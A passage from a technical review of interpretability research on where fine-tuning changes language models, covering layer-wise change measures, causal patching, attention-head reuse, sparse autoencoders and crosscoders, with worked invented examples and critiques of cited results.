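| Pythia, equal steps | 0.373 | 0.805 | 0.956 | 0.881 | 0.767 | 0.702 | 0.479 | 0.000 |

Larger updates near the output probably explain a good part of BERT's profile. Under standard training, the final layer changed five times as much as the lowest one measured, but only 1.75 times as much when every layer took equal steps. The slope still kept 90% of its value, and so counts as surviving, because every layer moved further with equal steps. Relative to the average change across the seven depths, the slope fell by about 60%.

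Pythia's layers changed by different amounts, with the change peaking 40% of the way up. The slope was still zero because the rise before the peak cancelled the fall after it.

Billa chose a step size of 0.1% so that the total change would be comparable to that of standard training. But in these two examples, the sum over the seven depths was 2.2 times as large as in standard training for BERT and 5 times as large for Pythia. The control made the updates bigger as well as more equal, so either difference could have altered the profile. Repeating the control with steps small enough to match the totals would separate the two effects.

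The control can also damage the lower layers. Billa explains that SimCSE and Barlow Twins produce almost no gradient in the lower layers of decoders, so scaling up the updates there mostly amplifies noise. In OPT, the SimCSE change at the lowest depth rose from 0.009 to 1.19, near the maximum of 1.41. A negative slope in such a run is therefore weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, in which the lower layers barely moved.

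### Changes that build up along the way

Even if the upper layers still change more, that does not prove they hold more task-dependent content, because changes can also build up from layer to layer, as they may in ALBERT. If every layer added a change of the same size in an unrelated direction, the total would grow with the square root of the number of layers, and layer 12 would change √12, or about 3.5, times as much as layer 1. BERT's factor under equal steps is smaller, at 1.75.

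Accumulation alone could therefore produce BERT's remaining slope, although later layers may also dampen earlier changes. As a further control, researchers could give each layer random updates of equal relative size. Any resulting slope could not come from the task, so they could subtract it from the slope under equal steps.

### How steep and how concentrated

Billa reports two other regularities. First, the slope tends to be steeper when the new objective is further from the pretraining objective. To measure this distance before any fine-tuning, Billa ran the same text through the pretrained model under both objectives and recorded the gradient of each loss with respect to the final layer's vectors. The objective distance is the Procrustes distance between the two tables of gradients, which is small if both objectives would push the final layer in similar ways.

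In GPT-2, the distances and average slopes were:

| Objective | Distance from pretraining | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0 | 0.47 |
| Missing spans | 1.14 | 0.42 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.35 | 0.66 |
| SimCSE | 1.39 | 0.87 |

The rank correlation between distance and slope was positive in 8 of 9 models. If each sign were random and the models were independent, at least eight of the nine would agree in sign about 4% of the time. But each correlation uses only four or five objectives, and the models are not independent, because they share most of their objectives and three are closely related (two sizes of BERT, and RoBERTa).

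Distance from pretraining also does not fully explain the slopes. BERT's steepest slope, 1.09 on average, came from predicting whether one passage follows another, although SimCSE was a similar distance from pretraining. BERT's existing output head predicted "yes" for 88% of inputs, but only half the correct answers were "yes". Most examples therefore pushed the model in the same direction, which Billa thinks concentrated the change near the output.

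Second, the final layer's share of the change depends mainly on the architecture. Measured by CKA and averaged over objectives, it was 41% in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia, 69% in Mamba and 98% in GPT-2. These are shares of the total change over the seven measured depths, not over all the layers.

The final layer's share of the change depends strongly on the measure used. For GPT-2's standard run on next-token prediction, it is about 98% by CKA but 62% by Procrustes distance. For BERT's masked-word run, the figures are 44% and 27%. CKA may miss much of the change in GPT-2's middle layers, where Li and Subramani found that a handful of directions dominate. GPT-2's changes are more concentrated in the final layer than BERT's on either measure, but the 98% figure understates how much the lower layers change.

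### Other tests of the cause

Other studies of generative models find a similar pattern but explain it less fully. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports the largest CKA changes in the later layers of all four models it covers.

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared published base models with their fine-tuned versions. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 in the final layer. They also fine-tuned models themselves and measured how far the attention weights moved. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. They suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels down through the layers. This fits the position explanation,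 but they did not equalise the updates across layers, and useful changes could also be larger near the output because the task needs them there.

A particular concept may not change most in the layers that change most overall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying examples to copy. The average cosine similarity between the vectors before and after training fell from 0.99 in layer 1 to 0.49 in layer 28. But the direction that separates reasoning from memorisation changed most around layer 15 and less in higher layers.

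Wang (2025), in *Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers*, trained BERT-base on the sentiment dataset SST-2 for either one or eight passes, then fine-tuned it on another set of film reviews. Wang argues that a confident model passes little gradient to its lower layers and so adapts mainly by recombining features in the upper ones. With all layers trainable, the gradients on the layers' vectors were about 20 times smaller after eight passes than after one. But the gradients on the weights, from which the optimiser computes its updates, were only about a fifth smaller. In both the one-pass and eight-pass models, fine-tuning changed the representations most in the upper layers, by 0.02 to 0.04 on the CKA scale, so the large drop in the vector gradients made little difference to where BERT changed. Wang acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. The second task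 was also so close to the first that there was little need to rebuild the lower layers.

### Consequences for sentiment models

BERT, one of the models in the 2022 study, gives the strongest evidence that update size isn't the only reason the upper layers change most. Its slope stayed positive on all four objectives that Billa tested under equal steps. But none of Billa's objectives was sentiment analysis or another task with human labels. The closest was next-passage prediction, which has two classes and uses the classification token, and Billa did not run it under equal steps. A sentiment classifier also starts with a new, random output head, while Billa used pretrained heads or none, so the classifier's first gradients may be quite different.

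Billa's measurements are also coarser than the clusters. Each input contributes one vector, the average over all its tokens, so two groups of words could swap members with little effect on the result. All the training text came from Wikipedia. Most runs used a single random seed, which matters for slopes close to zero because the slope had a standard deviation of 0.14 across three standard runs of Pythia on SimCSE.

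The results therefore support Durrani and colleagues' finding that change is concentrated near the top, but they don't establish that BERT's upper layers reorganise around sentiment because of what those layers contained before fine-tuning. ALBERT is close to a natural version of the control because its layers share weights, so every depth receives the same update. Its class-tied concepts appeared as low as layer 3.

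One could test this directly by fine-tuning BERT on SST-2 twice, once normally and once with equal-sized updates in every layer, scaled so that the total change is the same, and then clustering the word vectors of both models. If class-tied concepts appeared in much lower layers with equal updates, their usual concentration near the output would be largely due to how training distributes its updates across layers. If they still formed only at the top, update size could not be the main reason, and the random-update control could help separate the effect of the layers' content from simple accumulation.

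## Whether the layers that change most do the work

Even if fine-tuning changes the upper layers most, those layers may not produce the new behaviour. A layer can change a lot, a probe can recover the answer from it, or the output can depend on it, but none of these implies either of the others.

In an invented example, a classifier has three layers and represents each film review with three numbers, which start at zero. Let s be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Layer 1 adds s to the first number, both before and after fine-tuning. Layers 2 and 3 add nothing in the base model. After fine-tuning, layer 2 adds half of the first number to the third, and layer 3 adds ten times the first number to the second. The output head uses only the third number. It outputs "positive" if that number is above zero, "negative" if it is below zero, and one of the two at random if it is zero.

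| Layer | Vector after the layer | Distance moved by fine-tuning | Probe accuracy | Accuracy with the layer switched off | Accuracy with the layer's old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (s, 0, 0) | 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | (s, 0, s/2) | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | (s, 10s, s/2) | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Layer 3 changes most, and its vectors would form perfectly polarised clusters, but it has no effect on the answer. Layer 1 does not change at all, yet the model performs no better than chance without it. Layer 2 produces the whole improvement, although its vectors move only a twentieth as far as those of layer 3.

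The last two columns measure different things. Switching a layer off tests whether the model's performance depends on that layer at all, while restoring its pretrained weights tests whether performance depends on the changes fine-tuning made to it.

### Estimating which connections matter

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares how much each layer changes during fine-tuning with that layer's causal importance in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of each model on sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, using two datasets for each task.

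They estimated importance with edge attribution patching. This method treats the model as a network of components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. The method has five steps:

1. Take an input such as "a sometimes tedious film" and make a corrupted copy that lacks the information the task needs, here by masking "tedious".
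2. Run both versions through the model and record what each component passes on.
3. For the original input, calculate the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong answer.
4. Use backpropagation to find how sensitive the margin is to small changes in each component's input.
5. For each edge, multiply this sensitivity by the difference between the original and corrupted signals, average over many inputs, and drop the sign.

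For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

$$S_{u \to v} = \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,(a_u(x) - a_u(x')) \cdot \nabla_v\, m(x)\,\big] \Big|,$$

where a is the signal that u sends, x′ is the corrupted input and m is the margin. If masking a word changes a signal by 2 units, and the margin rises by 0.3 for each unit, the estimated effect is 0.6.

The method scores all the edges without a separate run for each. But it relies on the margin changing in proportion to the signal on each edge, which may not hold for large changes, so the researchers also replaced the signals on the 400 highest-scoring edges with those from the corrupted input. Performance fell by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 randomly chosen edges.

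The large drop for random edges is puzzling. In another test, the models kept at least 90% of their performance with only the top 400 edges intact and the signals on all the others set to zero. If the models can work without nearly all the other edges, corrupting 400 of them should not do so much damage. A corrupted signal may disrupt the model more than a missing one, but the contrast leaves some doubt about how well the top 400 edges capture what the model uses.

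### How importance relates to change

To see how the important edges are spread over the layers, the researchers added up the scores in each layer and calculated the normalised entropy,

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell \log p_\ell,$$

where L is the number of layers and p is a layer's share of the total. The result is 0 if one layer has all the importance and 1 if every layer has the same amount. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. In a 12-layer model, 0.40 is equivalent to an even spread over about 2.7 layers, and 0.74 to an even spread over about 6.3. Importance is therefore uneven in all these models, but only the lower values fit the description of a few layers doing most of the work.

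Changes in attention, meaning how much each token draws on the others, had a higher entropy than the importance scores, so they were spread more evenly over the layers. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the importance scores include only the top 400 edges, which makes them look more concentrated, while the attention figures include every head.

The researchers conclude that the amount of change is only weakly correlated with importance. They base this on plots and report no correlation coefficient for it. The coefficients in their appendices are for other comparisons. Those of 0.71 to 0.72 measure how well edge rankings agree when different words replace the masked ones, and one of 0.5 for GPT-2 relates the number of important edges two tasks share to how much training on one harms the other. The entropies don't show whether change and importance are correlated either,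 because two quantities can be equally concentrated even if they peak in different layers.

Even a correlation coefficient near zero would not show that the changes are unimportant. Edge attribution patching measures what the fine-tuned model's output depends on, so in the invented example it would give layer 1 a high score even though that layer never changed. If a fine-tuned model relies largely on components that already worked in the base model, the correlation should be weak.

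Fine-tuning on one task usually made the models worse at a second, very different one. To test the effect of training more directly, the researchers froze the components that were important for both tasks and trained only the rest. In all nine combinations they tested, on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, the models did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%.

These are relative gains, so they can look large when little performance is left. If fine-tuning cut a score from 80 to 20, an 84% gain would bring it back only to 37. Freezing any large part of a model also keeps the model closer to its starting point. The experiment needs a comparison with freezing the same number of randomly chosen components, and a check that the partly frozen model still learned the first task, but the researchers report neither.

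### Where a change takes effect and where it starts

In at least one case, the layer that changed most mattered. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical advice. CKA fell most in the third-to-last layer. They then replaced that layer's vector with the base model's as the fine-tuned model wrote its answers.

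Replacing the fine-tuned model's vector with the base model's raised the share of answers that recommended urgent care by 11.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 20.4) on 93 prompts about urgent symptoms. The same replacement in the third layer had no significant effect. Copying the fine-tuned model's vector into the base model lowered the share by 18.3 points. As a control, Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on correct advice, and the replacement produced no significant increase in that copy.

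This shows that the harmful change passes through the third-to-last layer, but not that the layer's own weights produce it, because a vector near the top contains the results of all the layers below. In the invented example, replacing the whole vector after layer 3 with the base model's (s, 0, 0) would reduce accuracy to 50%, even though layer 3 contributes nothing to the answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise distinguishes the places where information takes effect from the weights it comes from.

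Researchers can look for the layers responsible for a change in behaviour by joining the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, a technique called model stitching. *Represented but misread* reports such a test on two models with published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Post-training had made the models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. Post-training also made several models better at judging whether negated statements were true. The weights responsible for that improvement were in the middle layers, so neither change started near the output.

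Some changes within a single layer also matter far more than others. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested this by copying the fine-tuned model's values into the base model, which was 36.3% accurate. Copying them along a set of directions that describe periodic patterns raised accuracy only to 37.3%. Copying them along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered about 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. A measure such as CKA, which gives one number for a whole layer, cannot distinguish between these two sets of directions.

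### Training only some of the layers

Zhao and colleagues found that representations changed most near the output. To test whether the most changed layers are the best place to learn a task, they divided each model into five equal groups of layers and trained only selected groups, using low-rank adaptation. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | All layers | Best selection | Groups in the best selection |
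|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | 28% | 37.5% | second |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 27% | 30% | second to fourth |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 29% | 32% | second and third |

The groups in the table are numbered from the input. Zhao and colleagues call the best-performing group in the 7B model "upper-middle", but their notation places it second from the bottom. Training only the bottom group gave 22% in the 13B model and 25% in the 32B model. In the 1B model, training only the top group gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all layers.

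The 9.5-point gain in the 7B model is large, but the 3-point gains in the two larger models are less convincing. Each score would have a standard error of about 1.3 points even if the test used all 1,319 GSM8K questions, and picking the best of several selections tends to inflate the gain by chance.

Another test on the 13B model used ten groups of layers and ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hateful text. Accuracy was 47.7% when the fifth group was trained and 38.2% when the last was. This again counts against training only the top layers. But if the task had two possible answers, as it usually does, even the best score is below the 50% expected from guessing.

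Zhao and colleagues also swapped groups of layers between existing base and fine-tuned models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, replacing the first fifth of the 13B model's layers lowered the score by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences amount to at most three questions in a thousand, so they are very weak evidence about which layers matter.

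The training results are more informative, but they show where a model can learn a task, not which layers it uses after ordinary fine-tuning. A model with frozen upper layers may learn the task in a different way. *Behemoth* (2026) reports such a mismatch in models that had learned artificial facts. Activation patching suggested that the first block mattered most at the position of a fact's subject. But when the researchers changed facts by fine-tuning, training the last blocks best preserved the model's accuracy.

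In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored each connection, or edge, in a model by how much the model's output depends on it, before and after fine-tuning on arithmetic. They then trained the base model again, with extra trainable parameters in the five layers whose edge scores had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On number sequences it was 92.2% compared with 81.7%, but on multiplication and division the difference was small (96.0% compared with 95.5%). Changes in edge scores may therefore matter more for training than changes in a layer's geometry.

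### A thin wrapper over an old skill

A fine-tuned model may behave differently because it has lost an old ability, or because it has learned to use that ability in another way. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argue that the second is more common. They built small models whose abilities they knew in advance, some by compiling a program into a transformer and others by training on strings generated by an artificial grammar.

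In one experiment, a model learned to count a chosen letter in a string. Most of its training examples concerned the letter a, and only 0.1% of the counting examples concerned b. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained one more b than a. The model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. The researchers call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

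Three tests supported this explanation. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the model's vectors. When retrained to count a's, the model reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had originally learned to count b's needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. When the original training included more examples of b, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

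They also tested models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. Several versions still wrote many stories with twists after the first step, so their quick recovery is weak evidence. The fairest comparison is with the two versions in which twists had become as rare as in a control model that had never seen any during pretraining:

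| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models recovered faster, so fine-tuning had probably left some of the old ability in place.

Jain and colleagues often traced wrappers to the second half of a model, which fits the idea that the lower layers keep general abilities while the upper ones adapt them to the task. But the counting experiment made a wrapper unusually easy to learn, since adding one always gave the right answer. The result also depended on the learning rate. At the higher of two rates, still only a tenth of the pretraining rate, probes detected less of the old ability when it was only superficially useful for the new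 task.

### The same attention heads before and after

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found similar reuse in full-sized models. They gave Llama-7B descriptions of what was in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...", and asked it to complete "Box F contains the". Using a form of activation patching, they found 72 attention heads that together perform the task. Some find the position of the right object and pass it to others, which use it to fetch the object's name.

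The same 72 heads were tested in three fine-tuned versions of the model. In each version, the output of all the other heads was replaced with its average, and the feed-forward layers were left in place.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, low-rank adaptation | 82% | 73% |
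| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original heads alone reach 88 to 97% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, while random sets of the same number of heads score 0 to 1%, so the original heads remain central after fine-tuning. But most of that accuracy was present before fine-tuning. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the original heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all the original ones. The additional heads had the same functions as the original ones.

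Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B was enough to raise its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. The base model could therefore use the improved signals without any change to its weights, although some of the improvement may have started in the layers below those heads.

The experiment covers one task, tracking objects, and three fine-tuned models. The models weren't trained on that task but improved at it as a side effect of learning arithmetic. Training a model directly on labels for film reviews could change it more.

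### When the base model lacks the skill

Reuse is easier when the base model already does the task fairly well. Wang and colleagues therefore chose arithmetic tasks on which Pythia-1.4B scored 16 to 40% before fine-tuning and 79 to 100% after full fine-tuning. The important components stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Most of the added and removed connections were in the middle layers. They see this as evidence that fine-tuning builds new circuits instead of only adding components to old ones.

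Part of the contrast follows from how a circuit is defined. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring edges, and a component counts as present if any of those edges touches it. A component can therefore lose most of its connections and still count as unchanged. Still, the result shows that we can learn little from a list of surviving components about whether they work together in the same way as before.

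Loos and Eberle (2026) found in *KV-Cache Patching* that reuse depends on what the model learns. They fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks with low-rank adaptation. A generative model stores a set of vectors for each token it processes and uses them to generate later tokens. Loos and Eberle had the original model generate its answers using the fine-tuned model's stored vectors.

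Habits such as answering in German mostly carried over to the original model, which could already write German and needed only a signal to do so. New skills, such as extracting records in a fixed format, mostly did not carry over because they required the fine-tuned weights during writing. Harmful tendencies carried over partly. For one model trained on bad medical advice, 4.8% of answers were misaligned when the original model used the stored vectors, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and none for the original on its own. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models depended less on the stored vectors, even for habits.

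### What this means for the concepts in BERT

The clusters are not enough evidence to call the generic concepts in BERT's lower layers "kept" or the polarised ones in its upper layers "the task".

A concept that survives in a low layer may still be essential to the task. A group of past-tense verbs could survive because the sentiment model uses it, or because training put no pressure on the model to break it up. In the GPT-2 classifier with planted actors' names, Eshuijs and colleagues traced part of the names' effect to the first layer's feed-forward network, so lower layers can contribute to a task even if their word groups look general.

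Polarised concepts are most common in BERT's last layer, layer 12. The output head reads only the classification token, so changing the final vectors of the other words could not alter the prediction. Like layer 3 in the invented example, the word clusters in layer 12 can show which class the model has assigned to a sentence, but they cannot influence that decision.

Word vectors in layer 11 and below can still influence the decision, because the classification token draws on them through attention. Researchers could measure this influence by copying only the vector for "film" at one layer from the review "The film is superb" into the review "The film is dreadful". If the prediction moved towards "positive", the class information in that vector would be contributing to the decision. If the prediction did not move, whichever layer was used, the polarised vector for "film" would only be a side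 effect.

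## Shared and new features in fine-tuned generative models

Fine-tuning a generative model often changes many behaviors at once, such as refusing harmful requests, keeping to a requested length or sounding polite. The model has no output classes for sorting its word groups. It may also represent the topic, language and format of the answer at a single token. Clustering cannot capture all of these because it puts each token in only one group. Ward clustering also cannot handle the roughly 200 million tokens that some studies of these models use.

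Researchers usually describe each vector in a large generative model as a sum of features, which are directions in latent space that can be active to different degrees. One token can have dozens of active features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns features from the vectors of a frozen language model. It has many more features than the layer has dimensions, but its training keeps most of them at zero for any given token. In the standard form, set out for example in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), an encoder turns a vector x into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

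$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second, called an L1 penalty, charges for every active feature in proportion to its activation.

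Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the autoencoder has three features: "film" with direction (1, 0), "praise" with direction (0, 1) and "complaint" with direction (0, −1). The encoder uses the same directions and a bias of −1 for each feature, and the decoder has no bias. For the vector (5, 3), "film" has an activation of 5 − 1 = 4 and "praise" has 3 − 1 = 2. "Complaint" comes to −3 − 1 = −4, which ReLU turns into zero. The decoder rebuilds the vector as (4, 2), with a squared error of 2. If λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.6, for a total loss of 2.6. The rebuilt vector is shorter than the original, and the penalty encourages this because smaller activations reduce it.

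Some newer autoencoders use a function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

### Similar vectors, different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses published autoencoders of this kind to study Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model from Google. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of four copies of the model, each on a different task: inference (MultiNLI, also called MNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), or calling software tools in a fixed format. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and the tool-calling task had 50.

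Chopra did not change the autoencoders, which had learned their features from the starting model. The table uses cosine similarity to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, first on its own vectors and then on the activations of 262,144 features.

| Task | Vectors, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
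| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the vectors hides a large change in meaning. The features change more than the vectors on this measure, but both change most in layer 22. On MultiNLI, the shortfall from 1 grows tenfold between layers 7 and 22 for the vectors (from 0.004 to 0.040) and 3.5-fold for the features (from 0.126 to 0.443). The vectors alone therefore show the usual concentration of change near the output.

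The gap between the two measures could have different causes. In the two invented cases below, every vector in the layer has a first coordinate of 20, which the autoencoder subtracts before encoding. The other two coordinates are features with a threshold of 2.

| Case | Before | After | Cosine of vectors | Cosine without the common part | Cosine of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large change | (20, 3, 3) | (20, 5, 1) | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
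| Tiny change | (20, 3, 2.1) | (20, 3, 1.9) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

In the first case, the common part hides a real change, so the feature measure is more reliable. In the second, almost nothing has changed, but one feature has fallen below its threshold, which sets its value from 2.1 to zero. Chopra's figures could come from either effect or both. Subtracting the average vector before computing the first cosine would show how much change the common part hides. To test the effect of the thresholds, one could shift the starting model's vectors in random directions, by the same distance as fine-tuning moved them, and measure how far the feature similarity falls.

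In addition, Google had already trained the starting model to follow instructions, so it was not a base model in the sense used so far. It probably refused many harmful requests before the new training began. The figures therefore describe retraining an assistant, which may need smaller changes than turning a base model into one.

### Does safety training act earlier?

Chopra also claims that safety training affects earlier layers than the other tasks do. The evidence comes from a search for the features that fine-tuning disturbs:

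1. Find the main directions along which fine-tuning moved the vectors in a layer.
2. Push the starting model's vectors a typical distance along each direction and count how many features switch on or off.
3. Mark a direction as an outlier if it causes unusually many switches.
4. For each outlier, list the ten features that switch most often.

For safety training, this gave 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. The other tasks had 10 in layer 7 and between 10 and 50 in layer 22. But the method lists exactly ten features for each outlier direction, so these numbers only show that safety training had three outlier directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, not how many features changed or by how much. Safety training also changed layer 7 less than MultiNLI or GSM8K did on both measures in the table above, so the claim has little support.

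Chopra concluded from the same lists that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features, especially those for computer code. In layer 22, code accounted for four of the 10 features listed after fine-tuning on MultiNLI (40%) and five of the 20 listed after GSM8K (25%). These shares would be surprising only if code features were much rarer in the dictionary as a whole.

### The trouble with separate dictionaries

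A frozen autoencoder can describe changes only in terms of the starting model's features. If fine-tuning created a new concept, that concept would appear as a mixture of old features or as reconstruction error. Training a second autoencoder on the fine-tuned model avoids this. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for a fine-tuned model had fewer active features per example in deeper layers, while those for the base model had roughly the same number in every layer. This could mean that the fine-tuned model's deeper layers make fewer distinctions, as one would expect if they had reorganised around a task.

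However, the features of two separately trained autoencoders are hard to match. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and found that they shared from about 6% to 71% of their features, depending on the model and layer. A feature that appears only in the fine-tuned model's autoencoder may therefore be due to the random seed rather than fine-tuning.

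One solution is to start from the old dictionary, so that every feature keeps its counterpart. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) does this with small 12-layer models trained on five languages. The researchers fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German, then continued training its dictionary on the fine-tuned model's vectors. Their dictionaries also use sparse features, but they predict the output of the feed-forward layers instead of rebuilding a vector.

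The features changed most in the late layers and hardly at all in the first layer. Features that changed a lot also became longer, which Harrasse and colleagues link to stronger activations. They describe the changes in the last layer as small rotations or rescaling. But they counted a feature as highly changed only if the cosine similarity between its old and new directions was below 0.5, a turn of more than 60 degrees. Rescaling alone would leave the cosine at 1. Some features therefore changed much more than this description suggests, although continued training of the dictionary could explain part of the turn.

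### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024, and it works as follows for a base model and a chat model:

1. Run the same text through both models and take each token's vector from the same layer of each.
2. Combine the two vectors into a single list of feature activations.
3. Rebuild the base model's vector from this list with one decoder, and the chat model's vector with another.
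4. Train the encoder and both decoders to reduce the two errors while keeping few features active.
5. For each feature, compare the lengths of its two decoder directions.

For feature j, the activation and the two rebuilt vectors are

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big),$$

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

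Since both models share the activation, any difference in how they use a feature has to appear in the decoder directions d. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's vectors, its direction for the base model should shrink towards zero. The relative norm difference measures this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)}\right).$$

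Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature base-only if the score is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. Four invented features show how this works:

| Feature | Length in base model | Length in chat model | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| past tense | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | shared |
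| politeness | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | none |
| refusal | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | chat-only |
| website menus | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | base-only |

A feature is labeled chat-only if its length in the base model is anywhere from zero to a fifth of its length in the chat model.

### How the penalty makes old features look new

Early crosscoders used an L1 sparsity penalty, equal to each feature's activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, added up over all features. Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only in two ways.

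First, it can erase the weaker side of a feature. Suppose a feature should contribute 2 to the chat model's vector and 0.8 to the base model's, so that its true score is 0.8. In a simplified version of the loss, the crosscoder chooses each contribution c to minimise

$$(a - c)^2 + \mu c,$$

where a is the true contribution and μ the strength of the penalty. The best choice is a − μ/2, or zero if that is negative. With μ = 1.6, the chat contribution falls to 1.2 and the base contribution to zero. The score rises to 1, and the feature looks entirely new even though the base model used it at 40% of the strength. The missing 0.8 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

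Second, the penalty does not favor one shared feature over two separate copies. A shared feature with an activation of 3 and a length of 1 in each model adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty. A base-only copy and a chat-only copy, each with the same activation and length, together add 3 + 3 = 6 and rebuild the same vectors.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature was present in the base model. They took the feature's activation and its chat direction and found the scale β at which this best fits the base model's vectors:

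$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \big\rVert^2.$$

They did the same for the chat model and divided the first scale by the second. The ratio is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models have to the same degree.

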